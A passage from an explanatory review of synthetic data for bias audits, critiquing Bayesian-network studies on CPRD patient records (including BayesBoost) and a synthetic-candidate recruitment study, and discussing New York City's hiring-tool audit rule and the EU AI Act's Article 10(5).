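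Tucker and colleagues' tests of combined attributes don't support their conclusion that the synthetic records differ from the real ones no more than repeated real samples differ from each other. They drew 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records and compared them on every set of two, three or four attributes, then repeated this ten times. If both samples came from the same distribution, the test would show a difference in about 5% of the sets.

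| Attributes in each set | Number of sets | Sets with a detected difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 25% |
| 3 | 1,771 | 33% |
| 4 | 8,855 | 41% |

The results for single numerical attributes are also hard to interpret. For systolic blood pressure, the cumulative distributions of the real and synthetic records differed by up to 6.3 percentage points. With 10,000 records in each sample, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance, yet the paper reports a p-value of about 0.07.

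Classifiers that predict stroke had similar ROC curves on real and synthetic records. An ROC curve plots the share of actual cases detected against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged. The formal comparison tested whether the synthetic curve helps predict the real one, which is a weak test because every ROC curve rises from 0 to 1. The comparison also pooled all patients, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers made similar errors on real and synthetic records for women or for ethnic minorities.

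The generator added no noise to protect privacy. Depending on the size of the file, 0.8% to 1.6% of records were exact matches between a synthetic and a real patient. Tucker and colleagues suggest flagging these matches, along with unusual patients, so that the data owner can decide whether to remove them. Removing unusual patients protects their privacy but leaves small groups with even fewer records.

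### Cutting a group and filling it again

Several of the same researchers then used Bayesian networks to add records for groups that a file under-represents. Draghi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BayesBoost*, use "bias" to mean this shortage of records, not a gap in outcomes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict a disease, and apply it to a separate validation set.
2. Select the patients whose predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.7, on the theory that the classifier is uncertain about them because the file has too few similar people.
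3. Enter each selected patient's attributes into a Bayesian network learned from the file, and draw new records with those attributes. If the network can't produce the combination, stop fixing some of the attributes, beginning with those that distinguish the uncertain patients least.
4. Add the new records to the file, which makes it 50%, 100% or 200% larger.

To test whether the method finds under-represented groups, Draghi and colleagues needed files with a known shortage of a particular group. They learned a Bayesian network from a complete file and drew records from it while limiting the chosen group's share. They then learned a second network from those records and drew the test file from it. In one experiment they reduced the shares of several groups at once, including women and older people. Women and people over 75 were then prominent among the uncertain patients, and the researchers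 took this as evidence that the method works.

The evidence for age is weaker than it looks. Older people have a higher risk of stroke, so a classifier might give many of them intermediate probabilities even if the file contained plenty of older people. A comparison with a file with no records removed would help rule this out.

The follow-up, *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data using synthetic data generators* (Draghi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), makes such a comparison for ethnicity. The researchers reduced the groups "White or not stated" and "Other ethnic group" and enlarged the rest. Both reduced groups then made up a larger share of the uncertain patients than of the file. On the unaltered file, the method instead identified Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, other Asian, Black Caribbean and Black African patients as the groups to enlarge. The detection step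 therefore responded to the reduction, but one of the reduced groups was the white majority, and the method may still miss the underrepresentation of a minority.

The next table gives the accuracy and AUROC of classifiers tested on records from before the cut. The BayesBoost column is for files that BayesBoost doubled in size. SMOTE is an older method that interpolates between similar records until people with and without the disease are equally common.

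| Disease | Original file | After the cut | BayesBoost | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or heart attack | 79.2% / 0.85 | 59.7% / 0.78 | 75.3% / 0.80 | 71.5% / 0.81 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 89.3% / 0.87 | 70.0% / 0.76 | 84.3% / 0.87 | 74.5% / 0.87 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 82.0% / 0.84 | 71.0% / 0.80 | 79.7% / 0.82 | 70.5% / 0.82 |

BayesBoost recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it ranked patients no better than SMOTE. SMOTE's accuracy was probably lower because it balances the training file so that half the patients have the disease, which leads the classifier to flag too many healthy people. On the uncut data, accuracy also rose without an improvement in ranking. For atrial fibrillation, tripling the file raised accuracy from 88.8% to 94.1%, but AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.80 to 0.79.

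These figures cover all patients together, so they don't show whether predictions improved for the groups that had been cut. Draghi and colleagues also tried selecting patients by fairness criteria instead of uncertainty. When they used equalized odds, the share of actual strokes that the classifier detected rose from 30% to 82%, and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 73.1%. They write that the fairness measures did not always improve but don't publish the values.

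Generated records also can't supply missing facts about a group. The added patients' outcomes come from a network learned from the dataset in which the group is underrepresented, so they reproduce whatever patterns appear in the group's few original records. Both papers also start from CPRD's synthetic datasets, one with 499,344 patients and the other with 779,546, rather than real records. If CPRD's generator had already lost a difference between ethnic groups, BayesBoost could not restore it.

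Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, report results by ethnic group. They compared BayesBoost with four neural generators, including CTGAN and DECAF, on 10,000 of CPRD's synthetic patients and on a public diabetes dataset of 1,879 people, generating 150 datasets with each method. BayesBoost preserved correlations best, and random forests trained on the heart data it generated were 91.9% accurate, compared with 91.4% for those trained on the original records.

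The BayesBoost data reproduced error rates across ethnic groups much less faithfully. Alattal and colleagues scored equalized odds as a ratio to Asian patients, where 1 means equal treatment. With the original heart data, the ratios they identify as furthest from 1 were 1.19 and 1.23, both for white patients. With BayesBoost data, the ratio was between 1.50 and 1.71 for Black patients, depending on the classifier, and between 0.46 and 0.60 for the "other" group. BayesBoost had nearly doubled the share of some minorities, and Alattal and colleagues warn that adding too many minority records can introduce new bias.

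The neural generator TVAE kept equalized odds closest to those of the original data overall, but the example file shown for diabetes contains no Asian patients. A good fairness score for a classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that its training data include every group.

### Synthetic job candidates

In *Improving Fairness Assessments with Synthetic Data*, Van Els, Graus and Beauxis-Aussalet tested an international recruitment company's prototype on synthetic people generated without a Bayesian network. The prototype scores candidates for vacancies using 111 attributes, which do not include age, gender or nationality. Those three excluded attributes define 24 groups, some of them too small for a reliable comparison.

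The generator was a Gaussian copula, which converts every column to a normal distribution, stores the correlations between columns, and draws new records from them. Like the design with hidden variables and weights described earlier, it has to put categories such as nationality or job type in numerical order. Van Els and colleagues generated 521,074 synthetic candidates from 43,595 real ones. They chose the synthetic sample size with a power calculation, which gives the number of records needed to detect a difference of a given size. The calculation assumes that every record adds new information, which is not true of synthetic records.

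Van Els and colleagues planned to compare candidates with the same interview result and check whether the system underestimated some groups more than others. The paper doesn't report those differences, and the company's privacy rules barred the researchers from publishing the size of each group. The paper mainly evaluates the synthetic data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with the real data was 0.76 for numerical columns and only 0.29 for categorical ones. The privacy score was 0 for gender and nationality, meaning that an attacker could infer them. The researchers conclude that their methods are "not yet mature for real-life application".

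The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) generated a recruiting dataset to demonstrate how to measure and reduce bias. Few recruiting datasets are public, and those either had quality problems or lacked sensitive attributes. The description of CDEI's dataset doesn't mention a Bayesian network learned from real applicants. The records contain 13 attributes, including sex, race, qualifications, work experience and gaps in employment, plus whether the applicant got the job. Men and white applicants got the job more often.

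CDEI used equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of white and non-white applicants. This makes the demonstration clearer, but it removes the problem of small groups that led van Els and colleagues to generate data. Because the applicants don't represent any employer's actual candidates, an auditor can use the dataset to learn how to calculate a gap, but not to find out whether a particular hiring program has one.

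### Test data under New York City's rules

New York City prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes this calculation as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines. It also defines the ratio itself, so the calculation doesn't depend on those guidelines remaining in force.

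An audit must normally use historical data, which is collected while employers are using the tool. The rule defines test data as any other data used for an audit. Employers may rely on test data only "if insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". They must then explain why they did not use historical data and "describe how the test data used was generated and obtained". An employer that is about to use a tool for the first time may therefore rely on test data if there isn't enough historical data.

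The city's worked example shows that historical data can be insufficient for small groups. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a rate 0.79 times that for white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data.

The rule does not specify how closely test data must resemble real applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the city "has not set requirements for test data", to leave room for best practices to develop. Records from a Bayesian network would therefore seem to qualify, but so would records from a network in which the attributes are independent, and any tool that ignores sex and race would pass a test on those records.

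The same document says that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". An employer therefore can't fill in a missing race column by using census data to assign each real applicant a probable race. The rule might still allow the employer to generate wholly artificial applicants from the same probabilities and submit them as test data. The two datasets would give the same selection rates, apart from random variation, and would miss the same gaps. Bayesian networks generate rows of a table, so their output is of little direct use for testing tools that read résumés or analyse video interviews.

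The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, and the city's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed that version as adopted in July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The law doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool that does badly in an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

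### Synthetic data under the EU AI Act

New York tells auditors to use real records first, whereas under the EU's AI Act organisations are expected to consider synthetic or anonymised data before they process sensitive data about real people. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if this "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". Providers must also record why other data would not do. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 extended this permission to more organisations but kept the requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary", which would be hard to argue if synthetic data were good enough.

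The condition covers special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a bank doesn't need this permission to compare its approval rates for men and women, although ordinary data protection law still applies.

The condition creates a practical difficulty for ethnicity, because somebody has to process real data on ethnicity to learn a network that includes it. A provider without such data could combine its own file with a census table, but the resulting records can hide a large gap, as with the earlier lender, whose 40-point decision gap vanished. A provider could use a similar calculation to argue that synthetic data are not effective for its system. The article doesn't specify how large an error in the measured gap would make synthetic data ineffective, so regulators and courts may have to decide.

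### Evidence from deployed systems

No published audit of a deployed decision system appears to have used records generated by a learned Bayesian network. The earlier comparison by Zaccour and colleagues comes closest, since it included PrivBayes, but it audited classifiers trained for the study. The recruitment study tested a company's prototype with a different kind of generator, and the CPRD studies evaluated patient data and methods for improving it, not a program doctors were using.

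An audit based on a Bayesian network could still exist unnoticed. New York employers publish their audit summaries on their own websites and may remove them six months after they last use the audited tool. Anyone looking for such an audit would have to search those sites one by one for a summary that describes the generator in enough detail to identify it.
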